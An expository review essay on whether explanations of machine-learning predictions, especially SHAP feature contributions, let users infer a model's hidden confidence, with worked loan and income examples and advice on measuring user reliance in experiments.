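# Whether Explanations Let Users Read a Model's Uncertainty

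## Confidence, explanation and reliance: the notions and the claim

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine-learning model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Researchers have studied this arrangement in fields including medical diagnosis, lending and pretrial detention. The person makes the final decision because no model is right every time. Someone who knew which recommendations to doubt could overrule the wrong ones and accept the rest.

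Two kinds of information might help with that: a confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and an explanation, which is an account of what in the case led the model to that answer. The field of explainable AI develops methods for generating explanations, and users often get an explanation without a score. It is an open question how well users who see only the explanation can work out the model's confidence in an answer, and then follow confident answers more readily than doubtful ones.

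### A loan without a score

Suppose a woman of 34 asks a bank for a loan of 15,000. She earns 42,000 a year, owes 9,000 elsewhere, has held her job for two years and missed one payment last year. The bank's model, trained on past loans, predicts that she will repay. Beside the prediction, the loan officer sees an explanation showing that her income counted in her favour and the missed payment against her. He does not see that the model put the probability of repayment at 0.58. For an earlier applicant, the model made the same prediction with a probability of 0.96, and the screen looked much the same. Hidden confidence is a probability like these, which the model computes but the user does not see.

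*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) defines the confidence score as the model's predicted probability for the most likely outcome. With two possible outcomes, the score runs from 0.5 to 1. For example, if a loan model gives repayment a probability of 0.3, it predicts default with a confidence of 0.7. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes how two common types of model produce the score. Logistic regression computes a probability for each answer directly, while for a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote), the score can be the share of trees that voted for the winning answer.

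A confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if its predictions with confidence p are correct in a fraction p of cases, so that of a hundred answers at 0.58, about 58 are correct. Zhang and colleagues showed some participants the score as a frequency, "correct N times out of 10" on similar people, after checking that their models were calibrated, because otherwise the message would have been false. Many models are poorly calibrated. *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (2021) lists poor calibration among the known faults of uncertainty estimates and notes that some models offer no such estimate.

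Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) point out in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that calibration is also separate from accuracy. If 80% of all applicants repay, a model that predicts "will repay" with 0.8 confidence for every applicant is perfectly calibrated but does not help a lender choose among them. A calibrated model can still make confident mistakes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reproduce two photographs that an image classifier mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%. These two errors do not show that the classifier was badly calibrated, because a calibrated classifier would be wrong about 17% of the time at 83% confidence and about 12% of the time at 88%.

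### Noise and ignorance

A model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) gives the example of two loan applicants with identical data, one of whom repays while the other defaults. No model given only those data can predict both outcomes correctly, however many past loans it was trained on. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome given the data available about the case. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. If a bank has lent almost only to salaried employees, its model has few similar cases to draw on when the next applicant is a self-employed diver who earns his whole year's income in two months. Data from more loans to people like him would reduce this uncertainty.

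Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with one person guessing whether a coin will land heads and another guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Both may be at 50%, but only the second can remove the uncertainty by checking a dictionary. What counts as irreducible also depends on how the case is described. If the bank starts asking about savings, the two identical applicants may no longer be identical, and what had counted as irreducible noise would then disappear.

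An ordinary confidence score mostly reflects noise in the data. Bhatt and colleagues explain that the usual output layers of a classifier express aleatoric uncertainty as a function of the input, and that few models express the epistemic kind. *Machine Learning* (2025) locates epistemic uncertainty in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A single trained model applies just one setting of those numbers. Given the diver, a logistic regression extends the pattern it learned from employees and may well return 0.95. Detecting the epistemic uncertainty requires training several models and checking whether their predictions for him differ. So with most models, even a user who could read hidden confidence perfectly from an explanation would get no warning about cases unlike anything in the training data.

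### What the user sees

Explanations can be global, describing the model as a whole, or local, concerning a single prediction. Experiments on decision-making mostly use local explanations, which may take several forms.

Feature importance is the global explanation. The officer sees a ranking of how much the model uses each feature across all loans, perhaps income first, debts second and age last. The ranking is the same for every applicant, so it cannot by itself distinguish the 0.58 from the 0.96.

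With feature contributions, he sees a signed number or a bar for each of this applicant's values, showing how far the income pushes the prediction up, for example, or the missed payment pushes it down. Zhang and colleagues explained income predictions with such bars, using orange for values that raised the likelihood of a high income and blue for values that lowered it. Another bar showed the starting point, a person average in every respect.

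A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the case that would have led the model to a different answer. The officer might read that the model would have answered "will default" if the debts had been 11,000 instead of 9,000. The size of the required change, here 2,000, is the counterfactual magnitude.

A nearest-neighbour explanation consists of similar past cases with their known outcomes. Here it could be five earlier borrowers with similar income, debts and record, three of whom repaid. The officer has to judge how similar they are and what the three-to-two split means.

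A written rationale is a short text, such as "She has a steady income and modest debts, and one late payment is not enough to outweigh them." It reads like a colleague's note and may contain words of doubt, but those words may or may not match the model's probability.

### Trust, reliance, understanding and awareness

People use the word "trust" for several things that an experiment has to distinguish. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers, treats trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as the observable behaviour of accepting or rejecting its advice. Someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

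Reliance is following the model's prediction, and it can be measured in two ways. Suppose the officer writes down his own prediction before he sees the model's. Over a hundred applications they disagree on twenty, and in twelve of those he switches to the model's answer. His switch percentage is 60, and his agreement percentage is 92 because his final answer also matches the model's in the eighty cases where they agreed from the start. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts only the disagreements, defining the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the model when the two recommendations differ. The reliance gap is reliance on high-confidence predictions minus reliance on low-confidence ones. If the officer switches in 80% of disagreements when the model's confidence is high and in 50% when its confidence is low,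 his gap is 30 points.

Guo and colleagues separate the losses due to how often a person follows the model from those due to which occasions they choose. How often they follow it is close to trust in general, while choosing the right occasions is trust calibration, which means relying on the model when it is likely right and not when it is likely wrong. An explanation can make people follow the model more often without helping them choose when to follow it. In the experiments of *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Some studies use "trust calibration" for a comparison between whole models. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust objectively better models more than worse ones. A user could pass that test and still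 treat every prediction of the better model alike, so the results do not apply to the loan officer, who has one model and many applicants.

Uncertainty awareness is the ability to tell which predictions the model is less confident in. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, list it with understanding and trust calibration as something a good explanation should provide. None of the three guarantees another. A loan officer may understand the model well, knowing that income weighs most and which way a larger debt would move the prediction, yet be unable to tell which of two "will repay" predictions the model is less confident in. If he instead had only a warning light that came on whenever confidence fell below 0.6, he would have some uncertainty awareness but no understanding. He might also notice the light and approve the loan anyway because the branch is short of its lending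 target, which would be awareness without trust calibration.

Overreliance is usually defined as following the model when it is wrong. This definition is awkward when a user correctly reads high confidence in a prediction that happens to be wrong, because following it counts as overreliance even though the user did nothing foolish. Fok illustrates the problem with the two identical loan applicants. The model gives the same advice on both, but the definition makes it right to follow that advice for one and wrong for the other, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok calls this outcome-graded reliance and prefers a strategy-graded standard, under which reliance is appropriate when the model can be expected to do better than the person.

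Such cases occur in real data. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a small study in which five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and its uncertainty score. A third of the questions paired a wrong prediction with low uncertainty, and another third paired one with high uncertainty. The experts agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, which the paper treats as overreliance. But the 30 responses combine both groups, and only agreeing with a high-uncertainty error means ignoring a warning. An expert who agreed with a low-uncertainty error may just have trusted the score.

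The user's confidence in their own decision is a separate notion. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' average self-rated confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when explanations were added to the model's predictions, but their accuracy did not improve. A user's increased confidence after seeing an explanation is therefore poor evidence that they have learned how confident the model was.

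### The claim and its four premises

The claim is that explanations let users read a model's hidden confidence and so make better decisions. Bhatt and colleagues observe that the field has mostly treated explainability as a stand-in for transparency and often overlooked uncertainty, so many systems already show explanations. If these also conveyed confidence, designers would not need to add a number that many users find hard to interpret. The claim also draws on a broader intuition, "we trust what we understand", which *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) identifies as a shared assumption of the literature. In design guidance, Google's PAIR group, which publishes a guidebook for designers of AI products, advises helping users to calibrate their trust. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) goes further and expects users to know from the explanations which predictions to trust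 and when to rely on their own judgement. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020 that the same hope underlay the development of local explanations and that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested it in AI-assisted decisions.

For the claim to hold, four things have to be true together:

1. The explanation contains the confidence.
2. The user can extract it.
3. The user acts on it.
4. Acting on it improves decisions.

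We can tell whether an explanation contains the model's confidence by examining the method, without a user study. Feature importance clearly does not contain it. Feature contributions plausibly might. Zhang and colleagues suggest that perhaps no feature stands out when the model is unsure, and that in theory one could infer the confidence by adding up the contributions. However, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) objects that methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction to estimate what drove it, ignore the model's uncertainty. It adds that explaining an uncertain prediction may give users a false sense of confidence, which would be worse than conveying nothing.

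Extraction concerns what real people can get from an explanation. Guo and colleagues remark that an explanation gives nothing new to a perfectly rational decision-maker who already has the case and the recommendation and knows how both relate to the truth. It can therefore help only by sparing real users work that they could not or would not do, so information that takes arithmetic to recover may be of little use to a loan officer. An explanation can also help without conveying any confidence. In Fok's example of a maze, a highlighted path lets the user quickly check that a way out exists, so the model's confidence no longer matters. A loan officer has no such check on the day he decides, so the model's confidence matters much more to him.

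A user who has worked out how confident the model is may still not act on it. Raees and Papangelis mention that people follow a system too much when they believe it is superior, and too little when they have faith in their own ability. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports an example of the second effect. Each extra point of confidence that participants had in their own first answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation.

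Finally, acting on the model's confidence improves decisions only if the user can replace a doubtful prediction with something more accurate. Suppose a calibrated model answers a hundred applications at 0.95 confidence and another hundred at 0.58. An officer who always follows it is right about 153 times. If he instead follows the advice about calibrated trust, he relies on the model for the confident hundred and on his own judgement for the doubtful hundred. His total rises to 160 if he is right in 65% of the doubtful cases, but falls to 150 if he is right in only 55%. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they showed participants the confidence scores directly. Participants followed the confident predictions more than the doubtful ones, but their final decisions were no more accurate, probably because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them.

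## How to tell whether a user has read hidden confidence

A bank's loan officers might accept the model's confident predictions more often than its doubtful ones, although the screen never shows them the confidence score. The explanations may not be the reason, because officers who had never seen one could show the same difference. The reliance gap depends on the cases as well as on what the officers can tell about the model.

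### A gap without any explanation

Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so a user can agree more often with the model's confident predictions without having read its confidence. Suppose an officer writes down his own answer before he sees the model's. On confident predictions, the model is right 95% of the time and he is right 75% of the time. On doubtful ones, the figures are 58% and 55%. If his mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the two initially agree on about 73% of confident cases and 51% of doubtful ones. If he then switches to the model's answer in half of all disagreements, whether the prediction is confident or doubtful, he ends up agreeing with 86% of the confident predictions and 75% of the doubtful ones, a reliance gap of 11 points.

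Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in real data. Participants who saw no confidence scores switched to the model's prediction at about the same rate whatever its confidence, but their final agreement with the model was still higher for confident predictions. Showing the scores widened this difference.

A user's own doubts can also shift the gap in the opposite direction. Users are less sure of themselves on hard cases and so more willing to accept the model's answer, which raises reliance on its doubtful predictions. In an experiment on predicting salaries, *Why not both?* (2023) reports that participants' self-rated reliance was 7.8% lower when they were confident in their own answer, but only 2.4% higher when the model was confident. The experimenters separated the two kinds of confidence by showing each participant four cases that were easy for both people and the model, four that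 were hard for both, four that were easy only for people, and four that were easy only for the model. When experimenters cannot balance the cases this way, the main protection is a control group that sees the same predictions without an explanation.

### The change in the gap

If a study has a control group, the evidence is how much the gap changes when users get an explanation. Here is an invented example with two explanations, A and B, and equal numbers of high-confidence and low-confidence predictions.

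| | Agreement with high-confidence predictions | Agreement with low-confidence predictions | Reliance gap | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 75% |
| Explanation A | 86% | 78% | 8 points | 82% |
| Explanation B | 84% | 64% | 20 points | 74% |

Explanation A raises users' agreement with both confident and doubtful predictions, and raises it slightly more for doubtful ones. Explanation B raises agreement with confident predictions by 4 points and lowers agreement with doubtful ones by 6, which doubles the gap between the two. Only B shows any sign of conveying the model's confidence, but a researcher who looked at average agreement alone would conclude that A increased reliance and B did almost nothing.

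A regression can test this directly. Let E be 1 if the user saw an explanation and 0 otherwise, and let H be 1 if the model's confidence was high and 0 if it was low. Then

reliance = b₀ + b₁E + b₂H + b₃(E × H)

In the example, b₀ is 70, the agreement with low-confidence predictions when there is no explanation. The coefficient b₁ is the effect of the explanation on agreement with low-confidence predictions, +8 for A and −6 for B. The coefficient b₂ is 10, the gap in agreement between high- and low-confidence predictions when there is no explanation. The coefficient b₃, on the interaction term E × H, is the change in that gap when the explanation is added, −2 for A and +10 for B. Only b₃ can show whether the explanation helped users separate confident from doubtful predictions.

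Because each decision is a yes or a no, researchers often fit a logistic regression, which uses odds instead of percentages, and this can affect the result. Without an explanation, the odds of agreement are 4 to 1 for confident predictions and 2.33 to 1 for doubtful ones, a ratio of 1.71. Explanation B raises the ratio to 2.95, so its effect is clear on either scale. Explanation A raises the ratio very slightly, to 1.73, even though it shrinks the percentage gap by two points. It is safer to report the percentages along with the coefficient, and to be wary of an interaction that appears on only one scale.

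Explanation A has a close counterpart in practice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system. Those who also saw written explanations followed correct advice in 74.6% of cases, against 69.9% for those who did not, and wrong advice in 62.3% of cases, against 60.0%. Their decisions were significantly more accurate because the advice was right three times out of four and they followed it more often. The interaction between having an explanation and the advice being correct was 0.143 in log odds (standard error 0.165), which is indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy can therefore improve without users becoming any better at choosing when to follow the model.

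### Final agreement or switching

In these examples, reliance means that the user's final answer agrees with the model's. This measure uses every prediction, but it also counts coincidental agreement. In the published version of the salary experiment, *Why not both?* (2025), participants rated their reliance below 3 on a 7-point scale in 29% of the trials in which they and the model agreed. They had mostly followed their own judgement and happened to reach the same answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases where the user and model initially disagreed, on the grounds that other cases do not clearly signal reliance.

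Coincidental agreement also makes a real effect look smaller. If an explanation led the officer from the earlier example to switch in 60% of disagreements over confident predictions and 40% of those over doubtful ones, instead of 50% of both, his switching gap would rise from 0 to 20 points. His agreement gap would rise by only about 8 points, because he already agreed with most of the confident predictions.

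Measuring only how often users switch after an initial disagreement excludes coincidental agreement, but it also discards most of the data. An experiment with 32 predictions per person, half of them confident, would leave this officer with about four disagreements over confident predictions and eight over doubtful ones. *Why not both?* had this problem with a little over a hundred participants and 16 trials each. The preprint reports that isolating the disagreements greatly reduced its statistical power, and it describes the switching patterns only qualitatively.

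The disagreements are also an unrepresentative sample. Someone who contradicts a prediction made with 0.95 confidence has probably either misread the case or noticed something the model has no data on, and these two groups should respond differently to an explanation. Zhang and colleagues automatically made an answer final if the participant initially agreed with the model, so participants who then saw signs of doubt in the explanation could not change their answer. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) partly avoids this problem by recording how users' confidence in their answer changed, including when they had agreed with the AI from the start.

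Measuring switching requires a first answer before the advice appears, which many real users never give. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies asked for one. A loan officer who sees the recommendation as soon as he opens the file is in a different position from someone who has already chosen an answer. Switching is the better measure of whether users have read hidden confidence where there are enough disagreements, but the interaction test is worth running on both switching and agreement. If only the agreement gap changes, a likely cause is that the two groups initially agreed with the model at different rates.

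### Asking users directly

Measuring reliance tests whether users can extract the model's confidence and whether they act on it, so an unchanged gap doesn't show which step failed. An experimenter can find out by asking users how confident they think the model is.

One way is to ask users for a number: "How confident is the model in this prediction, from 50 to 100%?" Another is to ask them to compare cases, as Le, Miller and colleagues (2022) did in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*. *Explaining the Uncertainty in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Le, 2023) describes the task, in which participants see several cases and pick the one where the model will be more confident. Comparing cases is easier than estimating a probability, and guessing between two cases gives a score of 50% on average.

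Ranking predictions by confidence and estimating their average confidence are different abilities. Consider three loans on which the model's confidence is 0.58, 0.76 and 0.96, an average of 0.77. One loan officer estimates 0.80, 0.88 and 0.97. He ranks them perfectly, but his average is 0.88, which is far too high. A second officer answers 0.77 every time, so she gets the average right but can't tell which prediction has the lowest confidence. A third could answer 0.96, 0.76 and 0.58, which also gives the right average but reverses the order.

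A reliance gap depends on ranking, since an officer who can rank the loans by the model's confidence can at least check the most doubtful first. But the level matters once he applies a threshold. If the bank reviews anything below 0.70, the officer who ranked the loans perfectly but estimated them all at 0.70 or higher reviews none of them, and the loan at 0.58 goes through. Each user's score should therefore have two parts: how closely his estimates follow the model's confidence from case to case, and how far they are off on average. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) makes a related distinction for language models between a calibration gap and a discrimination gap.

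Direct questions need a control group as well, because when an applicant has a high income and a clean record, a user could guess from those facts alone that the model is confident. The question also has to be about the model's confidence only. Answers to "How sure are you that this prediction is right?" mix the model's confidence with the user's own opinion of the applicant.

Trust ratings can also be a misleading substitute for asking users directly how confident the model is. In *Why not both?*, one group saw explanations together with displayed confidence scores. Its trust ratings were 12.3% higher for confident predictions than for doubtful ones, but its ratings of its own reliance hardly varied with the model's confidence. An experimenter who asked only about trust would have missed this difference. A direct question also has a limitation, because it draws attention to confidence. A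 loan officer who can rank three loans by the model's confidence when asked may never think to do so in ordinary work.

### Other ways to be misled

The most common substitute for a model's confidence is whether its prediction was correct. Experimenters know which predictions were wrong, so they compare how often users follow right and wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis found two measures based on this comparison in about half of the studies they reviewed. Relative AI reliance is how often a user who starts out wrong switches to the model's correct answer, and relative self-reliance is how often a user who starts out right keeps that answer when the model is wrong.

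These are sensible measures of good decisions but poor measures of whether a user has read the model's confidence. For example, a calibrated model might make a hundred predictions at 0.80 and a hundred at 0.70. A user who reads its confidence perfectly might accept all of the first hundred and reject all of the second. He would then accept 80 of the 150 right predictions (53%) and 20 of the 50 wrong ones (40%). His reliance gap would be 100 points by confidence but only 13 by correctness.

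*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that one group of participants switched to the AI's suggestion in 76.7% of disagreements when it was right and in 73.3% when it was wrong. The paper reasonably infers that the explanations did little to help these participants tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. How well these rates also measure their ability to tell confident suggestions from doubtful ones depends on how much the AI's confidence differed between its right and wrong answers. Users can also reject a wrong prediction without having read the model's confidence, as when an officer happens to know that an applicant's employer is about to close.

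The cleanest study design varies confidence and correctness separately. The blood-cell study in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* came close, but none of its predictions were both right and uncertain, so an expert could reject every uncertain prediction just by spotting the mistake. The useful comparison is between its certain and uncertain wrong predictions, though five experts are too few to support firm conclusions.

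A miscalibrated model causes a different problem, because users may have good reason to ignore its confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that modern neural networks are often wrong when highly confident and can be right when they are not. If a loan model is correct 70% of the time at confidence levels of both 0.58 and 0.95, an officer who has learned this should rely on it equally at both levels, and equal reliance is then a sign of good judgement. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) points out that some studies simulated the AI's confidence, while others used a model's probabilities without measuring their calibration. Simulation is especially problematic here because if the experimenter makes up the confidence and a real model produces the explanation, the two may be unrelated.

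The choice of cases affects the size of the gap. *Why not both?* counted predictions below 65% as low confidence and those above 80% as high, and left out everything between. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence, which gave participants many more low-confidence predictions than they would normally see and lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 75%. Both choices make an effect easier to detect, which is reasonable for testing whether users can read confidence at all. But the resulting gap is not an estimate of the gap at a bank where most predictions fall between 70% and 85%.

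Feedback can lead users to behave as if they had read the model's confidence from the explanation. If the officer learns after each loan whether the model was right, he may notice that it does badly with self-employed applicants and start overruling it on them, without getting anything from the explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave feedback after every trial, but this alone seems not to have been enough, since participants without scores still switched about equally at all levels of confidence. *Why not both?* showed outcomes only in 12 practice trials. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people base their reliance on different things once they learn how well the model performs overall. Results from experiments with and without feedback are therefore hard to pool, and within one experiment both groups need the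 same amount of feedback.

Finally, many experiments are too small to support a finding of no effect. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so in a balanced experiment its standard error is about twice that of the explanation's average effect. Suppose explanation B doubles the gap from 10 to 20 points, and an experimenter tests it on nine people, with nine more as controls, each judging 16 confident and 16 doubtful predictions. Even if every judgement were independent, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 14 points, and the experimenter would detect the change less than a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 36 people in each group. Detecting a two-point change that often would take over 800 in each group.

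Nine people saw explanations in Zhang and colleagues' second experiment. Displayed scores had a large enough effect to show up in groups of that size, so the explanations probably conveyed much less than the scores did, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect from explanations. Splitting the data makes effects even harder to detect. The preprint of *Why not both?* reports that displayed scores significantly improved accuracy overall but not among confident or doubtful predictions taken separately, and calls this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole vanishes or reverses in the parts. But halving the data could by itself make the effect lose significance in each part.

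Mishra and colleagues handle the problem better. They calculate that their experiment could reliably detect average effects on accuracy of 3.70 percentage points or more, and they treat anything smaller as a bound, "not as evidence of absence". A study of hidden confidence can do the equivalent by reporting a confidence interval around b₃. A finding of no effect is convincing only if that interval excludes every change in the gap large enough to matter, and the experimenter should decide how large that is before collecting the data.

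## What feature contributions reveal about confidence

The feature contributions from SHAP, one of the most popular explanation methods, contain the model's confidence. But a user can recover it only if the display shows every number that must be added up, and several common design choices leave some of them out.

### Adding up the contributions

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP as a way of dividing a prediction among the features of the case. It starts from a base value, which is the model's average output when nothing is known about the case, and gives each feature a contribution such that

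model output = base value + contribution₁ + contribution₂ + … + contributionₙ

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. To see why it holds, suppose a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from education and occupation alone. Its average output is −1.0. Knowing only the person's education raises the expected output to 0, knowing only the occupation raises it to −0.4, and knowing both gives 1.0. Education therefore adds 1.0 if it comes first and 1.4 if it comes second, and SHAP takes the average, 1.2. Occupation adds 0.6 or 1.0, for an average of 0.8. In either order, the two steps add up to 2.0, the change from −1.0 to 1.0, so the averages do too. With more features, SHAP averages over every possible order. This soon becomes too much to compute, so in practice SHAP usually relies on samples.

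The output is often in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means 50%. According to the documentation of SHAP's *waterfall plot*, this is the default for XGBoost, a common type of model that combines many decision trees. Log-odds of z correspond to a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is negative, the model predicts that the person does not earn over $50,000, and its confidence is 1 − p.

Suppose a larger income model has a base value of −1.0, a probability of 27%, and predicts that each of three people earns more than $50,000. Features not in the table contribute nothing.

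| | Contributions | Log-odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | education +1.6, occupation +0.9, age −0.3 | −1.0 + 2.2 = 1.2 | 77% |
| Shop manager | occupation +0.7, age +0.4 | −1.0 + 1.1 = 0.1 | 52% |
| Investor | capital gains +3.0, short working hours −1.9 | −1.0 + 1.1 = 0.1 | 52% |

Anyone with the base value, all the contributions and a calculator can work out the model's confidence exactly. A complete waterfall plot already shows the total, because its bars start at the base value and end at the model's output. However, a user unfamiliar with log-odds may not recognise that an output of 0.1 is close to a coin toss. The same contribution can also change the probability by different amounts. A contribution of +1.0 can raise a probability from 38% to 62%, but it raises 95% only to 98%. Experiments are needed to find out how many people work out the confidence from such a plot.

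The sum of the contributions is more dependable than the individual bars. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But for every method with the property the paper calls completeness, the contributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline. Two such methods with the same baseline could disagree about whether education or occupation mattered more for the engineer, and both would still total 2.2. Intuitive readings of SHAP values depend on assumptions about the model that may not hold, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns, but adding the values up does not require those assumptions.

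### Long bars and doubtful predictions

A user who looks at the bars without adding up their signed values can easily misjudge the model's confidence. The investor's chart has the longest bar of the three, almost twice as long as the engineer's longest, but the model is much less confident about her than about the engineer. The total length of the bars, ignoring sign, is no better a guide, since it is also greatest for the investor, at 4.9, compared with 2.8 for the engineer and 1.1 for the shop manager.

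Zhang and colleagues suggest that perhaps no feature stands out when the model is unsure. This fits the shop manager but not the investor, whose chart is full. The model can also be far more confident than it is about the investor when no feature stands out. If a person's features all contribute nothing, the chart is empty and the log-odds are −1.0, so the model predicts an income of $50,000 or less with 73% confidence.

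The shop manager and the investor have the same confidence for different reasons. He has little evidence in his favour, while she has strong evidence on both sides. *Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning* calls lack of evidence "vacuity" and conflict between strong pieces of evidence "dissonance". It makes sense for a user to look for more information about the shop manager, but to check the investor's two conflicting entries. If her working hours turned out to be a typing error and the correct figure contributed nothing, the log-odds would rise to 2.0 and the confidence to 88%. The user could not have learned where to look from the 52% score alone, so the contributions have some value even when the score is displayed.

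*Signed Evidence Flow* (2026) proves more generally that two cases with the same net evidence can have very different total amounts of evidence. When it relates conflict to confidence, it also counts the distance between the base value and the decision threshold as evidence. Counted this way, the shop manager has 1.1 for the prediction and 1.0 against it, the investor has 3.0 and 2.9, and the engineer has 2.5 and 1.3. Comparing the two totals by eye is therefore a reasonable shortcut if the base value has its own bar, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But confidence depends on the difference between the totals, not their ratio. Evidence of 2 for and 1 against gives 73% confidence, while 6 for and 3 against gives 95%.

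### What a display can leave out

Without the base value, a user cannot calculate the model's confidence. With a base value of 0 instead of −1.0, the shop manager's contributions would mean 75% confidence instead of 52%. Because the base value is the same for everyone, a user can still tell from the sums that the model is more confident about the engineer than about the shop manager. This comparison is unreliable between people with different predictions. Someone with a single contribution of −0.5 has log-odds of −1.5, so the model is 82% confident that this person does not earn over $50,000, even though 0.5, ignoring the sign, is less than half the shop manager's total of 1.1.

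The base value also depends on the reference point the developer chooses. Sarpong and Commey list several common ones, including the population average, a sample from the training data and an input of all zeros. If the developer measured the investor against a reference person with log-odds of 0.5, her contributions would total −0.4, and the evidence as a whole would seem to point against the model's answer. Users may not recognise the base value, since *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that different tools label it a "base value" or a "bias value". The paper also notes that in some displays the contributions add up to a score that is not the predicted probability.

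Rescaling the bars for each case obscures the model's confidence more. Suppose the software stretches every chart so that its longest bar fills the width. The engineer's bars then have lengths of 100, 56 and −19, and the shop manager's have lengths of 100 and 57. Apart from one short negative bar, the charts look the same, though the model's confidence is 77% in one case and 52% in the other.

Showing only the top few features can also hide a large part of the sum. For example, a case might have twelve features, with the three largest contributions being +1.8, +1.0 and −0.4 and the other nine −0.14 each. With a base value of −1.0, a chart of the top three implies log-odds of 1.4, or 80%. The nine missing bars add up to −1.26, so the model's actual confidence is 53%. SHAP's waterfall plot avoids this problem by combining the smallest contributions into one bar when there would be more than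 ten rows. SHAP's force plot places all the contributions along one line, but by default it doesn't label those under 5% of the case's total. According to the SHAP documentation, the force plot can mark its axis in probabilities instead of log-odds, but the developer has to turn this option on.

A chart of feature importance that shows only absolute sizes leaves out the direction of each contribution. If the investor's working hours had contributed +1.9 instead of −1.9, the model would have been 98% confident, but the chart would look the same. A common way to compute global feature importance is to average these sizes over a whole dataset, which also hides the size of each contribution in an individual case.

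When there are more than two possible answers, contributions normally explain the raw score of only one, while the confidence depends on all the scores. Suppose an image classifier gives "cat" a score of 2.0. Its confidence in "cat" is 79% if "dog" and "fox" both score 0, but 49% if "dog" scores 1.9 and "fox" still scores 0. The contributions to the "cat" score might be the same in both cases. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) describes a classifier whose top answers for one image were bassoon at 8%, stethoscope at 7% and horn at 7%. A map of the evidence for "bassoon" would not show how close the other two were.

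Even a complete display of LIME's contributions may add up to the wrong total. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Because the formula is fitted to all the copies, it can miss the model's output for the case itself. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's settings violate local accuracy, a second property called consistency, or both. Their variant, Kernel SHAP, uses a similar regression but gives infinite weight to the unaltered case, which forces the formula to match the model there. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) also treats local accuracy as the difference between SHAP and the original LIME. If LIME's formula gave the investor log-odds of 0.9, a user who added the contributions correctly would conclude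 that the model was 71% confident when it was only 52% confident. LIME's sums may still tend to rise with the model's confidence, but the method does not guarantee it.

### Negative contributions as an explanation of doubt

In the investor's chart, the −1.9 for short working hours is the obvious reason why the model is unsure. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (Chen, Du and Ji, 2022) proposes that negative contributions in general explain what lowers a model's confidence. In its main example, a language model classified a film review as positive with 69% confidence. The words "dreadful" and "hard" had the most negative contributions, and deleting them raised the confidence to 93%.

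Chen and colleagues tested the idea with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on three tasks: judging film reviews, detecting toxic comments and telling Democratic senators' tweets from Republican ones. They first calibrated the models by dividing the raw scores by a constant. For BERT on film reviews the constant was 4.59, which turns a raw confidence of 99% into 73%. With a correction this large, other displays could overstate confidence, because contributions that explain the raw scores would add up to the 99%.

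For 1,000 texts per task, they deleted the five or ten words with the lowest contributions, and the models generally became more confident. This result is partly true by definition, because one of their two methods defines a word's contribution as the fall in confidence when that word is deleted. Under that method, deleting a word with a negative contribution always raises confidence. Deleting several words at once is a somewhat harder test, since the words' effects might have cancelled out. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* reports a similar effect in images, where the average probability of the top answer rose as the experimenters removed negative evidence.

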